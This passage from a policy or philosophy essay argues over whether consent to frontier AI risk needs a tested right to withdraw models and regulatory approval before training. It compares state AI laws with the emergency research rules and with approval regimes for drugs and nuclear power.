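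Withdrawal also has to be physically possible. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded or that a foreign government has stolen. Strong security and a tested shutdown procedure, which are ordinary safety measures, would therefore also be part of the right to withdraw.

These arrangements would help a majority that wanted to stop, but not a minority. A government could lower the minority's risk and give it a fair hearing. If the government then went ahead, it would have to describe that as overriding a refusal, because the minority wouldn't have consented.

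### Whether elected governments already do this

Developers can reply that elected governments should set all these safeguards and already do. Illinois's law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Its legislators considered the dangers of frontier AI and required published frameworks, incident reports and audits. They could have required approval before training, but they didn't. On this view, a philosopher who calls for more is simply disagreeing with the voters' representatives.

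This argument has considerable merit. Congress didn't vote on the RAMPART trial either. An agency wrote the emergency research rule under powers Congress had given it, and hospital committees decided whether the trial could proceed. Most people exposed to a new technology get no closer to consent than that. Elected governments can also still change their AI policies and ban some of the technology, which gives the public a collective way to opt out if those governments act in time.

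But the emergency research rule requires someone to approve each study before it begins, whereas the state laws let the company decide whether to go ahead and have the state check what the company has published. Governments often regulate this way when mistakes are limited and correctable. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the government orders recalls if something is wrong. It requires approval first for drugs, airliners and nuclear power stations. AI's own developers say it might kill everyone, so it seems to belong with the products that need approval first.

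The state legislatures also represent few of the people at risk. California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million inhabitants, less than 1% of the world's population. Their legislatures can still do more than most, because several of the leading companies are in California. They could require the Illinois audit before training instead of once a year, ask the auditor to judge the risk as well as the paperwork, and let a state official block a model that fails. People in other countries would also benefit from these changes, but would still have had no say in them.
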